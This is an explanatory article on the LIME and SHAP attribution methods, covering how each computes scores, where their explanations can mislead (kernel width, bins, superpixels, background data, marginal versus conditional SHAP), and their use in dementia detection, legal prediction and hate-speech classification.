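# LIME and SHAP explanations in dementia detection, legal decision prediction and hate-speech classification, and how far they are valid

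## What LIME and SHAP explanations claim, and three ways to read them

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Each gives every input a score, positive if the input pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A year later, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Researchers now apply both methods to medical records, brain scans, court judgments and social media posts.

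### From a prediction to a chart

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, trained a classifier to predict diabetes using a public collection of medical records. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes, here "diabetes" and "no diabetes". For one person, the inputs include a glucose level of 99, an age of 30 and a body mass index of 34, and the output is a 0.235 probability of diabetes. A clinic could set a threshold, say 0.5, and treat anything below it as "no diabetes". But the patient can't tell from the output why the probability is 0.235 rather than 0.1 or 0.6.

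This classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs). A person can follow one small tree but not hundreds at once, so researchers call such a model a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and output but can't follow how it gets from one to the other. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps its workings private, as when a company sells access to a model without revealing how it works.

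A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, without changing the model. Viswan, Shaffi and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease Classification*, contrast this with models that people can read directly, such as linear regression or a single decision tree. LIME and SHAP are both post hoc methods that feed the model altered copies of the input and derive an explanation from the changes in its output.

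The form of an explanation depends on the kind of input. For a table of measurements, it is usually a bar chart with one bar per input, coloured by whether that input raises or lowers the prediction. Rawal and colleagues draw the diabetes patient's SHAP scores as a "force plot", a strip on which blue segments mark inputs that lower the probability and red segments mark inputs that raise it. Glucose is the largest blue segment, and age is red. For text, the explanation highlights words. Ribeiro and colleagues coloured the words of newsgroup messages green where they counted towards "Christianity" and magenta where they counted towards "Atheism". For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and shows only those that counted most. When an image model labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, the visible patches showed the fretboard.

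All of these are local explanations, meaning that each concerns one prediction. Researchers also combine the scores from many patients or documents in a single summary plot to produce a global explanation.

### What a single score means

A score is always a comparison with something. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this person and its average prediction over a set of reference examples, called the background data. If the average output in the diabetes case were 0.35, the scores for glucose, age and the rest would sum to −0.115. A LIME score is a weight in a much simpler model, usually a linear one, that approximates the classifier near one case.

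A feature's score can change sign when the comparison behind it changes. Rawal and colleagues ran their own method, Rule of Thumb, on the same diabetes patient. It also ranked glucose first, but it gave age a score that lowers the probability, where SHAP gave one that raises it. Both calculations may be correct, because they measure different things. A Rule of Thumb score measures how far knowing the patient's age should shift a guess about the model's output, while a SHAP score measures how the output itself shifts when this age replaces a typical one. A patient who sees only a coloured bar for "age" can't tell which of these it shows.

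Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the point is general: no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and its scores have meaning only relative to them. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated.)

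Even someone who knows the comparison can read too much into a score. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP score for age is −0.22. The doctor looks at other patients, sees that older patients have higher scores for age, and concludes that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

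Günther and colleagues show a case in which the SHAP scores for age rise with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, but raising that patient's age, with everything else fixed, lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because the prediction is the sum of all the scores, and a change in age can also change the other scores. For example, if the model gives weight to chest pain during exercise only in patients of a certain age, the score for chest pain shifts as the patient gets older. A plot of the scores for age leaves out that shift.

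The doctor's reading is safe if the model is additive, meaning its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. Most models that need explaining aren't additive, so the −0.22 only supports the claim that, for this patient with these other measurements, SHAP assigns to age 0.22 of the distance below the average output. This is different from the claim that older patients are at higher risk.

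### Faithfulness, plausibility and domain validity

The doctor in that example only wanted to understand the model. Other readers want to know whether an expert would accept the reasons on the chart, or whether those reasons are true of the disease. An explanation can meet one of these aims and fail another, so each needs its own name.

Two of the three terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. **Plausibility** is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice usually means how well it matches the reason an expert would give. The third term, **domain validity**, is whether the explanation leads the reader to a true conclusion about the disease, the law or the post.

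An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how these readings can differ. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. When the classifier labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, LIME picked out the snow. That explanation is faithful because the prediction did depend on the snow. But it is implausible, since no zoologist would identify a wolf that way, and it would be false as a claim about wolves.

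The explanation was useful because it was implausible. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing any explanations and 3 did afterwards.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous than the reverse, because nothing about it looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation only sounds right, the judge is giving legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

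Asking the judge to rate the explanation wouldn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell this by inspection, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need an explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, and so does agreement with reasons that human annotators have marked.

They don't think that better decisions show an explanation is faithful to the model either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights explain how the model reached its predictions.

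Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A handful of scores can't capture everything a complex model does, so any such explanation will misrepresent the model somewhere. In practice, it needs to be faithful enough for a given use and kind of input.

Domain validity can fail even when the model is good and the explanation is faithful. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a small example in which a model predicts diabetes partly from a measurement that is high in diabetics but also rises after a carbohydrate-rich meal. A carbohydrate-rich breakfast gets a negative score, meaning that it lowers the predicted probability of diabetes. This is sensible, because the meal could account for a high reading. But a reader who concluded that such breakfasts protect against diabetes would be wrong, and would need to know how food, blood sugar and diabetes affect one another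 to discover the mistake, because the scores don't contain that information.

Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods describe associations. The scores can be read as the causal effects of intervening on an input only under further assumptions, which studies rarely state.

SHAP comes in versions that differ in how they fill in an input they treat as absent. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the interventional version suits applicants who want to know why a model judged them as it did. With gene-activity data and a model that used few inputs, the observational version recovered more of the inputs that truly mattered. Researchers studying biology may therefore need a different version from those auditing a model.

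**Stability** also bears on all three questions. An explanation is stable if repeated runs, similar inputs or retrained models give much the same scores. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model to separate people who had had a heart attack from people who hadn't, using ten inputs and 1,500 participants from UK Biobank, a large health database. The four models were about equally accurate.

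Their SHAP rankings nevertheless differed a good deal. Body mass index ranked last in two models, seventh in one and third in another. The LIME explanations for a single participant also differed, with alcohol consumption counting towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two.

These explanations may still be faithful, because four models can reach similar accuracy in different ways and each chart may describe its own model well. But it is hard to learn about heart attacks from them, because the rank of body mass index depends on which model the researcher happened to pick.

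### Three tasks and a common study design

Dementia detection, legal decision prediction and hate-speech classification put these distinctions under different kinds of strain.

- **Dementia detection.** Physicians would use the prediction to choose patients for further tests or early treatment, on the basis of memory scores, brain scans or recorded speech. A false alarm puts a healthy person through scans and worry, and a miss costs a patient time in which treatment or planning could have helped.
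- **Legal decision prediction.** Lawyers and their clients would use a predicted outcome to decide whether to bring, settle or drop a case, and a court might use one to sort its caseload. An error can lead someone to abandon a claim that would have succeeded or, if a judge leans on it, to lose one that should have.
- **Hate-speech classification.** Moderators would use the score to decide which posts to remove and which to check first. A false alarm silences someone, possibly a person quoting the abuse they have received, and a miss leaves the abuse up for its target to read.

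LIME and SHAP are the default tools in much of this work. Rawal and colleagues call them the most common explanation methods in practice and put the two methods' combined citations at over 100,000. Salih and colleagues compared ten popular explanation tools by GitHub stars, and LIME and SHAP had the most.

For Alzheimer's disease, *Interpreting artificial intelligence models* (Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of the studies that explained their predictions used LIME or SHAP. That figure is probably a little high. It comes from an earlier review by Viswan and colleagues, which charts 77 pairings of an explanation method with a model. SHAP accounts for 33 of these and LIME for 13, which makes 60%, though a study that explains four models with SHAP can count four times. Vimbi and colleagues' own search found 50 studies of explainable Alzheimer's classification, and they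 kept the 23 (46%) that used either method. A fair summary is that the share lies somewhere between just under half and 70%, and the two methods dominate on any of these counts.

These shares cover only studies that use an explanation method. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies that apply AI to kidney disease, found an explicit explanation method in 16. Seven of those used SHAP, with or without LIME.

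Many of the studies that explain their predictions follow the same plan. The researchers train a classifier on a public dataset, report its accuracy on cases they had held back, then run LIME or SHAP and chart the inputs with the largest scores. They note that these inputs agree with what experts already know, and take the agreement as support for the model. In one example from Vimbi and colleagues' review, Yilmaz and colleagues classified the severity of Alzheimer's from brain scans with 99.9% accuracy. SHAP showed that the predictions were consistent with known signs of the disease, which the reviewers describe as "reinforcing its diagnostic validity".

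The last step of this plan measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. It supports the conclusion that the model has picked up the disease only if the chart is also faithful and there is some reason to think the experts would have rejected a bad model's chart. How far a study meets those conditions varies with its data. If every input is a memory test or the volume of a brain region already linked to dementia, almost any ranking will look medically sensible.

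"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, mostly used it for the opposite purpose, to detect faulty models. Its newsgroup classifier scored 94% on held-back messages. LIME then showed the classifier relying on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them from the atheism group. On a fresh set of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. The explanation was informative because it conflicted with what any reader knows. An explanation that agrees with the reader could come from a sound model, or from a faulty one whose fault the explanation missed.

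Some studies go beyond showing the chart. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies of software that helps clinicians make decisions, in which SHAP was the most common explanation method. Sixteen measured how closely the explanations matched the model, 10 checked whether the explanations held steady under small changes to the input, and 18 involved clinicians. These proportions are probably higher than in the field as a whole, because the review included only studies that evaluated interpretability, usability or trust in some form, and excluded those that scored poorly on a quality checklist.

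Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched much more widely in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Among 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability, they found 128 (0.7%) that included any kind of study with people. A keyword search will miss some of these studies, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the true share would be about 7%.

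## How LIME computes an explanation

LIME fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input and uses the formula's coefficients as its scores.

### The algorithm

LIME starts by dividing the input into parts that a person would recognise, which may differ from what the classifier uses. Many text classifiers convert words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so Ribeiro and colleagues built their explanations from the words. If a post has 20 distinct words, LIME represents each altered copy of it, called a perturbation, as a row of 20 digits, with a 1 for each word that is still there and a 0 for each word that is gone. The original post is a row of ones.

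In text, each part is a word, and switching it off deletes every occurrence of that word. In an image, the parts are superpixels, and switching one off covers it with a flat colour. In a table, a value such as a patient's age can't simply be deleted, so the standard software splits each column of numbers into four ranges, or bins, each holding a quarter of the reference data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The part is then "age falls in the same bin as this patient's age", and switching it off replaces the age with one from another bin.

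LIME then makes copies of the input with parts switched on or off at random. For text, it picks how many words to delete, from one to all of them with equal probability, and then picks which ones. For images, it keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability, so a typical copy has lost about half of them. For tables, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from that bin. By default, it makes 5,000 copies for text and tables and 1,000 for images. LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the predicted probability of the class being explained.

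Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each copy gets a weight:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy and $D(x,z)$ is the distance between them. Researchers call this function the kernel and $\sigma$ the kernel width. A copy identical to the original has weight 1, and the weight falls as the distance grows. A small $\sigma$ makes it fall quickly, while a very large one gives every copy nearly the same weight.

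The last step fits the surrogate model, the simple formula that stands in for the classifier near $x$. LIME chooses the formula that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

In this expression:

- $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the copy $z$, and $z'$ is that copy's row of ones and zeros.
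- $g$ is a candidate surrogate, and $G$ is the set of formulas LIME may choose from. In practice these are linear: a constant, plus one coefficient for each part that is switched on.
- $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared gaps between surrogate and classifier, with each gap multiplied by the copy's weight.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than $K$ parts, which caps the length of the explanation at $K$.
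- $\xi(x)$ is the winning surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME picks the $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, because finding the best $K$ exactly would take too long. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen parts by ordinary least squares. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

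### A classifier that needs two words

Suppose a toy classifier returns 0.9 if a post contains both the name of an ethnic group and the word "filthy", and 0.1 otherwise. LIME is applied to a post that contains both. With two words there are only four possible copies, so LIME can fit the surrogate to all of them without sampling.

| Words left in the post | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
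|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Group name only | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| "filthy" only | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.26 |

With equal weights, the score for "filthy" is the average output with the word minus the average output without it: (0.9 + 0.1)/2 − (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the group name. The constant is −0.10, so the surrogate predicts 0.7 for the full post, whereas the classifier returned 0.9.

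If the intact post has weight 1, each post with one word missing has weight 0.5 and the empty post has weight 0.25, both scores rise to about 0.53. As the weights of the altered copies shrink further in the same way, the scores approach 0.80, the amount the output drops when either word is removed. Any score between 0.40 and 0.80 is therefore correct for some kernel, even though the classifier stays the same.

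No choice of kernel lets a linear surrogate represent the rule "both are needed", because a linear formula can only add up separate contributions. A chart with two bars of 0.40 suggests that each word adds 0.40 by itself, but neither word adds anything alone. If the classifier instead returned 0.9 whenever *either* word was present, the LIME scores with equal weights would again be 0.40 and 0.40. The two bar charts would be identical, though the difference would matter a great deal to a moderator, since the second classifier flags every post that names the group.

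The problem grows with the number of parts a rule needs. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) worked out the scores for a simple detector that returns 1 when every pixel of a given shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels and the kernel is wide, each superpixel scores about $1/2^{p-1}$. For two superpixels the score is about a half, which matches the toy classifier (half of 0.8 is 0.40). For five it is about 0.06, even though covering any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0.

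Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing the user the result. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the equal-weights example R² is 0.67, so a surrogate can fit fairly well and still miss the rule completely.

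Another option is to change the surrogate. A decision tree can represent the toy rule exactly with two yes-no questions, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a neural version of such trees. However, most readers of these charts expect one signed score per word, which a tree doesn't provide.

### Random sampling

LIME mostly identifies the inputs that simple models use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model of tabular data, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, and that inputs the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise.

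The size of that noise depends on the input. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that the scores settle as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling a text's vocabulary multiplies it by about 500. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in their experiments 5,000 copies were plenty for a text of 29 distinct words. But for a long court judgment with 2,000 distinct words, LIME would have to estimate 2,000 coefficients from the same 5,000 copies.

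Measurements of the noise vary widely. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images and reports a consistency of 0.889 for standard LIME, where 1 means that every run ranks the superpixels identically. This counts only the ten superpixels with the largest scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.43 between runs on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, using LIME's default way of drawing superpixels.

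Several variants are designed to remove the noise. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide when it has enough copies, BayLIME combines the samples with prior beliefs about the scores, and DLIME replaces the random copies with real cases from the data. *ITL-LIME* (2025), which also uses real cases, measured how much the sets of selected inputs overlapped between runs. In one test the overlap was 0.79 for standard LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME. In another it was 0.87 for LIME, 0.99 for S-LIME and 1.00 for BayLIME. ITL-LIME and DLIME scored 1.00 throughout.

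These gains help anyone who needs to reproduce a chart, but they aren't evidence of faithfulness. A procedure with no randomness gives the same result every time, even if that result is wrong. The two-word example used every possible copy, so its scores are completely stable, but they still don't show the rule.

### Kernel width and bins

LIME's default kernels give substantial weight to samples far from the case being explained, although its explanations are meant to be local. Under the formula in Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis, a text that has lost half its words still has about half the weight of the intact text. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a weight of about 0.51 to a copy in which every value has moved to a different bin. An explanation of one patient's prediction is therefore partly an average over people who are very different from that patient.

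Narrowing the kernel causes other problems. LIME then needs far more copies before the scores settle, and a change in width can reverse an explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau, who know of no principled way to choose the width, give an example in which the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of reversal in a model trained on measurements of wine. They recommend wide kernels to avoid the range where signs flip, though this makes the explanation even less local.

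The earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) applied a modified LIME to a model that computes 10 times one input minus 10 times another. The two inputs matter equally, but at a width of 1 their scores were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53 the score for the subtracted input was zero. Their later paper shows that this can't happen in the standard software, because there the width doesn't affect a linear model's scores.

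The choice of bins can also reduce a score to nearly zero. For a linear model, the score depends on the difference between the average value in the bin containing the case and the average across the other bins. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, the data were spread evenly and the case lay near the middle of every column. The inputs had clear scores when each column was divided into four bins. With five, the case fell in the central bin of each column, where the two averages were nearly equal, so every score dropped to nearly zero.

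If LIME puts ages 60 to 70 in one bin, a 61-year-old and a 69-year-old whose other values also share bins will get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them quite different risks. A patient just across the boundary may get a very different explanation. LIME also draws each column independently, so it can generate an artificial patient with an excellent score on one memory test and a very poor score on a nearly identical one. The model's training data probably included no one like that, but LIME still uses the model's output for this artificial patient in the fit.

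In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) found so many modified versions of LIME that they built a website to help people choose between them. A study that says only that it "used LIME" leaves out the width, the bins and the number of copies, any of which could change its chart.

### Superpixels

For images, how LIME divides the picture matters as much as the kernel. The default method, Quickshift, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which works fairly well when the picture shows an object against a background. Telnoff and colleagues tested LIME on scanned documents, where the meaning is in the text and layout. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 types of document and explained its predictions for three of them, changing only how LIME divided the page.

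| How LIME divides the page | Rank correlation between runs | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels (compact patches) | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around blocks of text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that the parts should follow the structure of the document. However, a grid of 16 plain rectangles, placed without regard to the text, was the most stable of all. When they filled the space around the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Much of the gain in stability probably comes from having fewer parts to score.

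The stronger argument for text boxes is that they let LIME expose the network's reliance on identification codes printed on the pages. These codes give away the type of document, which is a known flaw in this collection. LIME often missed this reliance when it used superpixels, so a researcher using the default settings could have concluded that the network was classifying the pages on a sound basis.

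The colour used to cover a superpixel can also hide its importance. By default, LIME fills each superpixel with its own average colour. If the superpixel was already nearly uniform, filling it barely changes the image or the model's output. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that its score can then be close to zero even if it matters. On many brain scans, the fluid-filled spaces that enlarge as the brain shrinks are uniform dark patches of this kind.

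LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, however it divides the image into patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so no set of patches can explain the label.

### Broken sentences and fluent replacements

LIME deletes words at random, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad" or something even less like a sentence. It fits the surrogate to the classifier's outputs on these fragments. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond differently to fragments, so the surrogate may be a poor guide to how it handles real text.

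*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces words instead of deleting them. The method chooses which words to keep, and a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes replacements for the others so that the sentence still reads naturally. It makes only 20 altered copies of each text. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half of the copies and to push it towards a different label in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear surrogate, as LIME does.

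An earlier method, LLiMe, used a language model to paraphrase the whole text. This can change the tone, grammar and vocabulary at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the output. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts in the comparison, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets, and compared the scores with rationales, the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the label. The figures below give the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so a random order would score 0.5. SHAP, explained in the next section, is included for comparison.

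| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews) | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.681 |
| CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues call agreement with human rationales fidelity, but it measures plausibility. LIME's scores are also oddly low, and on two of the datasets it did worse than a random order. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to broken text, since the rest of a post stops making sense when a slur is deleted. That can't be the whole explanation, because the SHAP baseline also removes words and scored above 0.5 on both datasets.

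There is also reason to expect LIME-LLM's explanations to agree with people's regardless of which words the classifier relies on, because the method deliberately targets words that look important, such as strong sentiment words, and the researchers refined its instructions using human rationales from HateXplain's training data. The explanation can therefore reflect which words the language model treats as offensive. With the same classifier, replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the figure on the HateXplain posts from 0.627 to 0.550, and replacing it with Gemini 3 Flash raised it to 0.659.

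LIME-LLM's score for "filthy" also reflects how the output changes when the word is replaced, rather than removed as in standard LIME. The score therefore depends on the replacement, and "friendly" may move the output much further than "untidy" would.

For images, realistic filling hasn't made explanations more stable. *Inpainting Insights* measured agreement between runs at 0.852 and 0.723 for two methods that fill the missing superpixels with plausible scenery, compared with 0.889 for LIME's flat patches. Realistic copies might still give more faithful scores, but checking this requires a test in which the researchers know what the classifier relies on. The LIME-LLM comparison wasn't such a test and included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether the method would expose a classifier that flags posts for a bad reason.

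## How SHAP computes an explanation

LIME weights its altered copies with a kernel that someone has to choose, whereas SHAP takes its weights from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, the members are the inputs and the earnings are the model's output.

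### Averaging over every order

The toy classifier returns 0.9 for a post with both the group name and "filthy", and 0.1 otherwise. If the group name is added to an empty post first, the output stays at 0.1, and adding "filthy" then raises it by 0.8. In the other order, adding the group name raises it by 0.8. Each word's SHAP value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, which is 0.40.

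With more inputs there are more orders, but the calculation is the same:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is how much the output changes when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For example, three inputs have six possible orders, and $i$ comes first in two of them, so its contribution to the empty group has weight 1/3.

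The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four rules, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the output with every input present minus the output with none. In SHAP, that is the prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Symmetry.** Two inputs that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- **Null input.** An input that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
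- **Additivity.** If a model's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the same formula from slightly different rules in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Under one of these rules, consistency, an input's score can't fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group as before. They point out that LIME's usual kernels break consistency, efficiency or both. For example, the LIME surrogate with equal weights broke efficiency when it predicted 0.7 for a post that the toy classifier had scored 0.9.

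The axioms don't remove the ambiguity that affected LIME. If the classifier returned 0.9 when *either* word was present, the Shapley values would again be 0.40 and 0.40. The axioms also don't specify what $v(S)$ should be when some inputs are missing, and most disputes about SHAP concern this choice.

### What "absent" means

A model trained on 20 measurements needs 20 measurements, so nobody can simply leave one out. SHAP fills the gaps with values from the background data and averages the model's output over them. There are two ways to do this:

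$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal (or interventional) version keeps this patient's values for the inputs in $S$ and copies the rest from reference patients, whether or not they resemble this one. The conditional (or observational) version averages only over reference patients who match this patient on $S$.

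An example adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much this matters. Suppose patients take a word-recall test and a story-recall test, each scored 1 for abnormal and 0 for normal. The two scores always agree, and half of all patients score 1. The model looks only at word recall and returns that score as its output. For a patient with 1 on both tests, the values are:

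| Inputs present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word recall only | 1 | 1 |
| Story recall only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when story recall is present alone. The marginal version draws the word-recall score from all patients, half of whom have a 1. The conditional version draws it from patients with abnormal story recall, all of whom have a 1.

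In the marginal version, word recall adds 0.5 whether it comes first or last, so it scores 0.5 and story recall scores 0. In the conditional version, whichever test comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25. In both versions, the two scores add up to 0.5, which is the prediction minus the average.

Both sets of scores are computed correctly. The marginal scores show how the output would respond if the numbers entered into the program changed, and changing the story-recall number has no effect. The conditional scores show how far knowing each test result would shift a guess about the output. Story recall is as good a clue as word recall, so it gets half the credit.

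Conditional SHAP can give credit to an input the model never uses. This does not violate the null-input axiom, because the axiom applies to the table of values above, and story recall does add something in the conditional column. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the marginal version guarantees a zero score for unused inputs. An auditor who read conditional scores as a list of what a model uses could conclude that it uses ethnicity when it had never received that information.

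Like LIME, the marginal version runs the model on patients who don't exist, such as one with abnormal word recall and normal story recall. The model's outputs for these patients can change the scores. Suppose a second model multiplies the two test results. It gives every real patient the same prediction as the original model, but its marginal scores are 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0, only because the two models give different outputs for patients who don't exist. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models.

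Overlapping inputs also lower each other's conditional scores. If a third test always agreed with the other two, each would score about 0.17, although the model hadn't changed. On a chart, three good memory tests could then rank below an unrelated input with a score of 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. These are hard to estimate, so they assumed that the inputs are independent and computed marginal averages instead. As a result, many studies quote the conditional definition but report marginal scores.

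### The background data

The choice of reference patients can change the sign of a score. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the model's coefficient for the input. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a risk score for each year of age, and the patient is 70. Against memory-clinic patients with an average age of 78, age scores −0.08. Against adults with an average age of 48, it scores +0.22. The model and the patient are the same in both charts.

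Two inputs that a model treats identically can also get different scores. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two test results, each of which is 1 or 2. Suppose a patient has a 2 on both tests, and 90% of the reference patients have a 2 on one test but only 10% on the other. The common result gets a score of 0.1 and the rare one 0.9. They find this reasonable because the rare result sets this patient further apart from the average. A large score can therefore come from either an unusual result or an influential input.

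### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and the partition explainer

Exact calculation requires a value for every group of inputs. There are about a million groups for 20 inputs and a billion for 30, so the software mostly uses shortcuts.

**KernelSHAP** works with any model. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted linear fit returns exact Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and gives each copy the weight

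$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs and $s$ is how many are present. The weight is infinite when all the inputs or none are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model in both cases. For the toy classifier, the surrogate gives exactly 0.9 for the full post and 0.1 for the empty one. It pays for this by giving 0.5 to a post with only one of the words, where the classifier returns 0.1.

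An exact fit still needs every group, so KernelSHAP samples some of the groups and runs the model on each sampled group combined with each background row. With 500 groups and 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction takes 50,000 runs of the model. This is quick for a small model but slow for a large language model.

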